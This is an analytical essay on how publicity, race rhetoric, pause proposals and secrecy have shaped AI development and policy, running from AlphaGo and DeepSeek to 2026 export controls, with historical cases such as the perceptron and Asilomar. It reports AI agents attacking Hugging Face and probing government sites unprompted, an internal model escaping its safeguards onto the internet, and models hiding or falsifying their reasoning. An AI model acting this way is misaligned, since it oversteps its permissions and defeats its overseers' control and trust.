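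China had begun making AI policy before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. The State Council made AI one of the priorities of its "Internet Plus" strategy in July 2015. The day after Lee's last game, China's legislature approved a five-year plan that mentioned AI, too soon for the match to have had much influence on the text. A three-year programme for the AI industry followed in May 2016. The Obama administration published its own AI strategy that October, which gave Chinese officials another reason to write their own.

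AlphaGo probably made AI a higher priority for the Chinese government and helped the supporters of AI there get a bigger plan, much as alarm about Japan helped DARPA in 1983. China would probably have had an AI policy without it. The effect didn't depend on rumour, since DeepMind had published its method and anyone could study the games.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to the plan's publication. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told senators that restrictions on technology such as facial recognition could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. The Pentagon's request for AI funding grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called for a fivefold increase in military AI spending and tighter controls on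 exports of chip-making equipment.

The Biden administration imposed broad controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment in October 2022. The evidence linking the controls to the commission's report and related research centres is fairly good, because some people who had worked on the report or at the centres later helped write the policy. The 2016 Go match in Seoul had contributed to a Chinese industrial plan, which then contributed to these American restrictions on China. Each government was responding to a real development, but also saw it as a move against itself.

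### DeepSeek R1 and American politics in 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the presidency and revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The investor Marc Andreessen then called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". When Nvidia's shares crashed a week after the release, Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry.

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, argued that R1 proved the president right to revoke Biden's order, which Sacks said had "hamstrung American AI companies" (quoted in Transformer). Trump had promised the revocation during his campaign, so R1 can't have been the reason for it. The argument is also weak. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and Sacks gave no evidence that this requirement had helped R1's Chinese developer catch up.

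Other large decisions came before Nvidia's shares crashed on 27 January, too early to be responses to the panic. On 21 January Trump announced Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, which OpenAI and its partners had been negotiating for months. On 23 January he ordered his staff to write an AI action plan.

DeepSeek's clearest effects on policy were limited. Texas banned its app from government devices on 31 January 2025, and members of Congress proposed a similar federal ban a week later. The leaders of the House committee on China also cited DeepSeek when they asked the administration to consider restricting the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. The administration restricted the chip in April, and Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on unsold stock and commitments. In July the administration said it would let sales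 resume.

Americans disagreed about how their government should respond to DeepSeek's R1. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2025 that the model made export controls more important, because Chinese companies with good methods would do even better with more chips. Nvidia and Sacks preferred to sell American chips abroad so that other countries would depend on them. Both sides said they wanted to beat China, and both saw R1 as support for a policy they already favoured.

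By the end of 2025, the Trump administration no longer relied on DeepSeek to justify describing AI as a race. It had called its July action plan "Winning the Race". In December Trump signed an order against state AI laws. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), he intended it to ensure that the United States "wins the AI race". The government had also renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes 2025 as the year in which Washington moved from managing shared risks to competing over technology. The new administration had begun that shift before most Americans had heard of DeepSeek, though DeepSeek made it easier to defend.

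### Claude Mythos and the return of government control

In 2026 the same administration moved in the opposite direction because of a new model. After the leak in March, Anthropic confirmed that Claude Mythos existed and said the model could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to selected organisations, including Apple, Amazon and the bank JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair important software before similar models became widely available.

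On 7 April Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several of the largest American banks to warn them about Mythos. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that they arranged the meeting at short notice. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back a public release "until our officials have figured everything out". The Bank of Canada met the country's main banks the same week.

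#### Was the alarm justified?

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) quotes an interview in which Sam Altman called Anthropic's warnings "fear-based marketing" and compared them to announcing a bomb and then selling bomb shelters. Altman was a competitor, but Anthropic did gain attention and influence because its model frightened the Treasury.

Later in April, the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found that it could complete a simulated attack on a company's network that would take an expert about 20 hours. Transformer judged it similar to Mythos, if slightly worse, at carrying out an attack. This independent evidence that the danger was real makes it hard to dismiss Mythos as a marketing invention. OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards against such use. Unless those safeguards worked, Anthropic's restraint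 had kept these abilities from the public for only a few weeks.

Restricting access to Anthropic's Mythos created a different kind of competition. Central banks and intelligence agencies outside the United States worried that they were at a disadvantage because nearly all the organisations with access were American. The NSA was reportedly using Mythos even though the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The European Commission confirmed on 1 June that it had reached its own access agreement, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

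#### The June executive order

Officials then drafted an order under which developers would show the government their most powerful models before release. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) links the draft directly to concern about models such as Mythos. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. He told reporters, "We’re leading China, we’re leading everybody", and he did not want to endanger that lead. *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Serena Booth, a computer scientist and former Senate adviser, who attributed the reversal to competing factions in the administration. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) recounts reports that Sacks, who had left his post by then, and other technology leaders had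 telephoned the president.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. According to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, the only major change from the leaked draft was a review period of 30 days instead of 90. Fear of losing to China had delayed the policy by 12 days and shortened the review.

Under the White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the NSA uses secret tests of models' ability to attack computer systems to decide which are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and under one clause, nothing in that part of the order authorises compulsory licensing. The scheme resembles a requirement in Biden's order, which Trump had revoked on his first day,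 except that Biden's requirement was compulsory. In the new order, the White House also promises to strengthen America's "global AI dominance".

#### The export controls of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, which had the same underlying abilities as the restricted model, Mythos 5, but more safeguards. Two days later Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told the White House that people could get around those safeguards. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that Amazon was answering a request for feedback from the administration. Amazon owned part of Anthropic, so it had a financial reason not to exaggerate. Officials spent about a day trying to persuade Amodei to withdraw the model voluntarily.

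On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable or Mythos, including people in the United States and the company's own staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it turned both models off for everybody.

The department used a method from its chip controls, in which it privately informs a company that a particular export needs a licence. It had often done this for sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of its use here unprecedented. The government did not publish the letter or its reasons for sending it.

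Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had seen only a narrow way round Fable's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read a piece of software and fix its flaws. It said the flaws Fable found were minor, already known, and could also be found by other public models, including GPT-5.5. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), an unnamed official instead blamed the directive on Anthropic's reaction to the government's concerns. Outsiders can't judge between the two accounts without the evidence. Some suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

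The controls lasted less than three weeks. In late June the government allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos. It ended the controls on 30 June, and both models were back on 1 July. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its future models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of such bypasses. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it wasn't clear what had changed to satisfy the government.

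#### Competition and control at the same time

OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 a limited release in the same month, and said that government vetting of the model's first customers should not become the long-term default. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could slow American companies and help Chinese ones. The administration therefore did to American companies what Sacks had accused Biden's order of doing, with much stronger measures.

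Critics with quite different politics concluded that the voluntary scheme was really compulsory. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that it was a system of compulsory approval, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called it voluntary "in name only". According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the government reportedly completed the framework in August but had not published it by 13 October. PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, a former adviser to Biden, calling the approvals "almost vibes-based" and blaming officials who had dismissed the risks and so hired no experts to prepare for them.

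The link between trigger and decision is much stronger here than for AlphaGo or DeepSeek. Officials named Mythos, met about it within days and wrote a policy for models like it. Fable's safeguards, as well as Mythos, then prompted the June letter. In both cases, publicity mattered less than the government's access to non-public information. The government had been discussing Mythos with Anthropic before the April announcement, and much of the information it acted on in June remains secret.

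### The dispute over race language

According to a New Yorker account repeated by Transformer, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" to build artificial general intelligence, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch.

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, distinguishes the effects of describing AI development as a race from the effects of an actual race. The language alone can do harm, because people who think they are in a race have less patience for safety work and public debate, and less trust in the other side. If it persuades governments to compete in earnest, developers may cut corners. If somebody wins, a small group could gain enormous power. Cave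 and ÓhÉigeartaigh wanted researchers and politicians to describe AI as something countries could develop for common benefit.

ÓhÉigeartaigh has since called the idea of a US-China race to decisive superiority a "dangerous fiction". Transformer's article, which draws on a paper that its author wrote with him and others, sets out the evidence. China's main AI strategy, AI+, is about spreading AI through the economy and doesn't mention AGI. The five-year plan published in March 2026 refers to AGI only cautiously. The government had not pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state project would require. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

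In *Situational Awareness* (2024), a widely read series of essays, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that AI would take over AI research within a few years and then improve so quickly that a small lead would become a decisive military advantage. He thought China could catch up by stealing American models, because companies protected them poorly, and by building power stations and data centres faster. He argued that the United States would have time to slow down for safety if it led by a year or two, but not if it led by only a few months.

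Aschenbrenner predicted that the Chinese government would start to race once it understood what AGI could do, so evidence about China's present plans doesn't refute this argument. That makes the argument hard to test, because the lack of a Chinese AGI project can be explained as the government not yet understanding, and the existence of one as the start of the race. Soon afterwards, Aschenbrenner set up an investment fund, which Transformer says grew to more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. He may be sincere, and investing based on his forecast is one sign that he believes it, but he profits if governments and companies believe it too.

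In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, listed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI as its first recommendation. It proposed long-term government contracts for AI and data centre companies. The commission gave little evidence that China was running such a project, although one of its members, Jacob Helberg, said that China was racing towards AGI. Helberg also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to the military.

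The two camps are partly talking about different competitors. Chinese companies compete at the frontier, as R1 and Kimi K3 showed, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. ÓhÉigeartaigh's evidence concerns the Chinese state, which could order a much larger effort than any of these companies can afford. Americans who cite a good Chinese model as proof of a national project are making the same kind of leap as those who inferred 500 Soviet rockets from one.

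Drexel, in *Promethean Rivalry*, treats the contest as real and compares its urgency to that of the nuclear and space races. Both sides could still lose it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate hearing in April 2026 that she wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, but that the AI would win any race between them. She accepts the rivalry but rejects speed as the answer to it.

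There is little evidence that race language has itself made China race. Transformer reports that at a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said the American action plan, with its talk of "global dominance", had made life harder for people in China who wanted safety rules. This one remark doesn't show that Chinese policy changed. The language hasn't prevented all cooperation either, since the two governments were reportedly considering official talks on AI in 2026, with Bessent leading the American side. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) had recommended such talks, and warned that countries would share less data and software if the United States treated AI as an arms race.

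### How race language affects public opinion

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested some of this language in a survey experiment, which they describe in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. All participants first read that analysts thought an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. Some then read one of three short news articles. The first argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead. The other two warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. One of these quoted Elon Musk, and the other quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who appealed to common humanity.

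In the experiment, the call to stay ahead had little effect on support for military AI or for cooperation with China. The warning with Musk's quotation reduced agreement with more military investment by 27 percent, while a similar warning with Hawking's had no clear effect. The one clear effect may therefore be due to the speaker, the wording or chance. More importantly, all participants had already read that a race was under way, so the experiment can't show what happens when people first hear that claim.

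In a Gallup poll of 3,128 American adults in spring 2025, 39 percent supported developing AI weapons and 48 percent opposed it. Support rose to 53 percent when Gallup asked them to suppose that another country was developing such weapons, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). The question was hypothetical and about weapons, but the answers suggest that a believable rumour about a foreign military project could turn minority support into majority support.

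The same argument is much less persuasive against regulation. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 most American voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead as a result. A survey of 2,299 voters a year earlier had a similar result. Republicans were more sceptical of regulation than Democrats, but more Republicans supported it than opposed it. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats thought it important for the United States to be the leader in AI.

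Voters' support for more weapons spending is compatible with their support for safety rules. Zhang and Dafoe similarly found that many people favoured both military investment and cooperation. Politicians who present the choice as speed or defeat offer fewer options than most voters want. When Trump called off the signing in May 2026 to protect the lead over China, he was responding to technology leaders who could phone him directly and not, as far as the polls show, to the public.

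## How publicity can slow development

Politicians and companies usually treat a rival's progress as a reason to hurry, but publicity can also slow AI development. Apart from discouraging followers, it does this in two main ways. Funders may withdraw when a technology disappoints people who expected too much of it. If a technology frightens people, its developers may hold it back, or governments may make them.

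### The perceptron

On 7 July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters a program by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. Running on a $2 million IBM computer, it learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right in about fifty attempts. The New York Times reported the next day that the Navy expected a later version to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The Navy planned to build the first such machine, a perceptron, within about a year for $100,000.

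A perceptron is a simple neural network. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold, t. When the output is wrong, it adjusts the weights. Rosenblatt's method will eventually find weights that work if there are any, but for some tasks that look easy there are none. Suppose a perceptron has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and should output "yes" only if exactly one of them is 1. When both are 0, the total is 0 and the output should be "no", so t can't be negative. Each weight must be above t, so that either input alone produces a "yes", but the sum of the weights must not be above t. No pair of weights can meet both conditions, because if t is zero or more, two numbers above t add up to more than t.

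Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved a series of such limits in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). A network with an extra layer between input and output can do the task, but nobody then had a good way to train one. Funding for neural networks was scarce until the mid-1980s, when researchers popularised backpropagation, a method for calculating how much each weight contributed to an error.

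The limits of early neural networks were real, and support had begun to move to other methods before Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* came out. But the publicity probably made the reaction harsher. Papert later admitted that some hostility lay behind the book, and said he and Minsky had been unhappy to see so much money and effort going into neural networks. The field was then neglected, and hardly anyone noticed when Paul Werbos described a form of backpropagation in his 1974 doctoral thesis. A busier field might have taken it up years earlier, although the computers of the 1970s were too slow to train very useful networks.

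### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated 49 Russian sentences into English, and newspapers wrote about a "bilingual machine". The researchers had picked the sentences themselves, and the program had a vocabulary of only 250 words. Léon Dostert, who led the work at Georgetown, predicted that machines might be translating in some important fields within three to five years.

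American agencies spent about $20 million on machine translation over the next decade. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), a group of scientists and linguists, told them that it was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. Most US government funding for it soon ended.

Technical limits and cost explain most of this cut. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had pointed out in 1960 that a program couldn't reliably translate "The box was in the pen" without knowing that a box can fit in a child's playpen but not in a writing pen. No program had that kind of knowledge. ALPAC also found that the government had plenty of human translators, so there would have been little demand for even a better program.

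Dostert's promises still affected what people counted as failure. Agencies that had expected only a rough aid for reading Russian papers might have been satisfied with what they got. ALPAC itself recommended further support for linguistics and for tools to help human translators. Some people carried on without the old grants. Peter Toma, who had worked at Georgetown, founded the translation company Systran in 1968, and the US Air Force soon used its software to translate Russian.

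### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field, to assess AI research. In his report, published in 1973, he wrote that no part of the field had yet had the major impact its researchers had promised. He mainly blamed the "combinatorial explosion". A robot that can choose between 10 actions at each step has 100,000 possible five-step plans and 10 billion possible ten-step plans. A program that handles a toy problem can therefore fail on a slightly more realistic one.

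AI research then survived at only a few British universities, including Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex, until the Alvey programme restored funding in the 1980s.

John McCarthy replied to Lighthill that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. His reply defends their competence but makes their promises harder to excuse. The combinatorial explosion was a real limit, but the promises also gave Lighthill a standard by which to judge the field, and the council gave a lot of weight to one man's opinion. A more sympathetic reviewer with the same evidence might have preserved some of the funding.

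Inflated promises played a clearer part in an American funding cut in the same decade. DARPA had hoped for a system that would obey a pilot's spoken commands. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Harpy, which came closer than any rival system to the programme's written goals but understood only sentences that followed set patterns. DARPA officials felt misled and ended funding worth about $3 million a year. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec later explained that such promises grew because people who had promised too much in one proposal didn't feel they could promise less in the next. A 1969 law requiring defence research to have a direct military purpose also contributed to the cut.

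A loss of grants doesn't necessarily shrink a field. The historian Thomas Haigh, who argues that there was no AI winter in the 1970s, found that membership of the leading American computing society's special interest group on AI grew from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 by mid-1978. Joining a society is easier than funding a laboratory, and the figures are weak evidence about Britain, but they don't fit a general collapse. Disappointment harmed particular methods and large laboratories more than AI as a whole, as it did in the bust of the late 1980s.

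### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer.

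In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in leading journals asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The danger was still unproven, and nobody had been hurt.

Researchers seem to have complied with the moratorium almost everywhere. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists but also lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated danger, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules in 1976. The moratorium lasted about seven months and affected a small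 part of biology, though the rules slowed some experiments for years.

This was a real pause, and it began with a published warning instead of a law. It helped that few laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on public money and nobody would lose a market by waiting. Companies soon put more strain on the later rules. In 1978 a Harvard team and the new company Genentech were competing to make human insulin in bacteria. The Harvard team used a human gene, so it had to work in a high-security laboratory in England. Genentech assembled its gene from chemicals, a method the rules did not cover, and succeeded first. Berg wrote in Nature in 2008 that scientists need to deal with such risks early, before companies dominate the research.

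### The 2023 letter

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks.

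No leading developer agreed to the six-month pause that the letter proposed. During those six months, Google announced that it was training a new model called Gemini, Anthropic released Claude 2, and Meta released Llama 2. Musk announced xAI in July, having registered the company about two weeks before the letter appeared.

OpenAI came closest to doing what the signatories wanted. Altman said in April that it was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. But he criticised the letter, and OpenAI had other reasons to wait, since GPT-4 was new and its successor would need far more computing power.

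Google was training Gemini during the six months the pause was meant to cover. No model released in that time clearly surpassed GPT-4, so someone looking only at released products could have concluded that the pause was working. When Google presented Gemini in December, it said the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests.

Berg had put off his own experiment before asking others to do the same, and any biologist could tell which experiments he meant. Most signatories of the 2023 letter, however, were asking other people to stop, and a company can't be sure before training a model whether it will be more powerful than GPT-4. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. He says the models were too weak to deceive people or act independently in any serious way, and he compares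 studying these behaviours in them to learning human psychology from bacteria. But his company, Anthropic, was trying to catch up with OpenAI in 2023, and governments could have used the six months to write rules even if researchers had learned nothing.

### Calls to slow down in 2026

*Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic asked AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors. In July it emerged that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. OpenAI temporarily halted development.

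On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" abilities to attack computer systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that the company paused some of its work on the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra as the company's reasons for strengthening its safeguards.

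Anthropic did not follow. It had just said in a 186-page report that its most capable models needed no pause if it kept to the safeguards described there, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's delay was also short. On 1 September, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly but limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Astra was publicly available by 11 September.

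That month, Amodei proposed slowing the whole field. He wrote that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer because AI was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet's equipment. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside every leading company, companies in democracies to agree on limits, and governments to seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Altman and Musk responded favourably. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman had already discussed, at a staff meeting, a voluntary pause with rival companies.

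Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Pro疑似泄露，“AI减速”又成空话* (2026), published on a Chinese business site on 19 September, argued that the slowdown was empty talk. Users had noticed a model on LM Arena with the same name as Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash but much better results, and guessed that it was Gemini 4 Pro. Others claimed to have found traces of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Much of this was doubtful. The scores circulating for Gemini 4 Pro had no official source, and the same table gave incorrect scores for Astra. But the article was right that work was continuing, and all three companies had newer public models by early December. This was consistent with Amodei's proposal, since he had written that pacing did not mean halting training, but it shows how little the proposal required of anyone at first.

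A week after the Huxiu article, OpenAI did pause training of its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that it did so on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites during the summer. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) instead attributes the pause to an internal model that had got round its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Publicity may have affected the timing, since the pause came so soon after the disclosure, but the incidents would have been a reason to stop even without it.

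### Slower releases and faster research

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or invented misleading versions of it. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

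Mills had more than two dozen sources, far more than Reuters cited for Q*, but they were unnamed, and "many employees" could mean a small or large share of the staff. The companies' replies made the story more believable. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

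Keeping a model internal doesn't necessarily slow research either. In August Anthropic described a "Model 2" that it had no plans to offer outside the company. Its staff were using Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said it routinely trained exploratory models that it didn't intend to release.

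A developer may work faster if it holds a model back, because it can use its chips for experiments instead of serving customers. Serving a popular model can take many chips. In September, demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan.

Research also accelerated while the companies talked about caution, according to the best available measurement. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI.

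Alarm about unreleased models can give legislators a reason to write new rules, but it can also give rivals a reason to hurry. Mills reported that both companies had models far more powerful than anything they had released, and a competitor reading that may conclude that it is further behind than it thought.

### How much time a delay buys

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) again rejected a full pause, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January or later. It would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using that model in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait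 perhaps 60 to 90 days.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated the effects with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project.

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days until AI has dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all office work |
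| 60–90 day wait after every new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months, respectively |

These estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low. The six-week delay has so little effect because researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime and can use the improvements when the run begins.

A 14-day wait to use a new model also sets a developer back by less than 14 days, because its researchers keep working with the old one. If the new model would make research 20 percent faster, the developer falls about 2.3 days behind, and if it would double the speed of research, 7 days. The wait therefore has the most effect when AI is doing the most to speed up its own development, which is when Amodei thinks restraint matters most.

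In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the offer hopelessly small. He compares it to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour instead of stopping. Even with six more generations of Claude before the most dangerous point, as he supposes, the waits would total only 84 days.

Amodei argues that six weeks is substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the delay set Anthropic back six weeks and a rival two months behind kept going, Anthropic's lead would shrink to about two and a half weeks. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, such a close race gives both sides a reason to take fewer safety precautions. If Lifland is right that the setback is only a few days, the delay is safer for Anthropic to adopt alone but slows AI down much less.

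Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay the same day. They proposed shared safety standards and changing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, which is different from matching Anthropic's delay.

The companies also have commercial reasons to want a common slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made his first proposal. A common slowdown could protect the leader's position, and a company that is behind might also welcome it if the leader has to slow down more. These motives don't make the safety concerns insincere. According to Fortune (2026), a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September said that its more senior employees were more worried. He blamed the decision to keep building on commercial pressure and the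 fear of less responsible competitors.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on 30 November despite the delay, but Reuters reported the same day that the company was about to announce a discovery in cryptography, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of slowing down.

### Prospects for legislation

Governments could require all developers to show the same restraint as one company. The strongest government intervention in 2026, the American export controls of June, took two existing models offline for less than three weeks and did not stop Anthropic from training new ones.

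President Trump opposed a slowdown even when developers asked for one. In September he agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". His administration has supported milder measures. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence encourages companies to accept outside evaluators like those at Anthropic.

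The midterm elections of November 2026 improved the prospects for stricter AI rules. Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January 2027. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) argues that strong AI legislation has become much more likely and that campaign groups in favour of AI safety did well. It also argues that AI decided few votes outside some local contests, so the result is poor evidence that alarm about AI changed the government. Any bill would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. Hearings are easier to arrange, and *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, predicts both hearings and subpoenas. These could force companies to disclose more about their internal models before Congress passes any limit on them.

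British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on 30 November for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, his office's announcement, he warned that AI might soon reach a point where it improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. The magazine Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September. A G20 agreement would cover both American and Chinese developers, which no British law could do alone. But waiting for that agreement could leave British rules voluntary for another year or more.

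## What secrecy and disclosure do to a race

A developer that wants to slow a race without waiting for a law can try to keep its advances secret. Rivals then have to find the method themselves, and may not realise they are behind. But if they suspect a secret, they may imagine a bigger advance than the real one and work faster. Physicists faced this problem in 1939, soon after the discovery that uranium nuclei can split, and many of their letters and telegrams arguing about it survive.

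### Szilard's plan for nuclear fission

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, a process called fission, the nucleus releases energy and a few more neutrons. These can split other nuclei and start a chain reaction, which grows if each fission causes more than one other on average. If each fission releases 2 neutrons, more than half of them must cause another fission, but if it releases 3.5, about 29 percent is enough. In early 1939 nobody knew how many neutrons each fission released, and whether a reactor or a bomb was possible depended on that number.

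Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how he suggested in 1935 that physicists share dangerous results only with laboratories in a few friendly countries. British physicists disliked secrecy and rightly thought that the reactions he then had in mind would not work.

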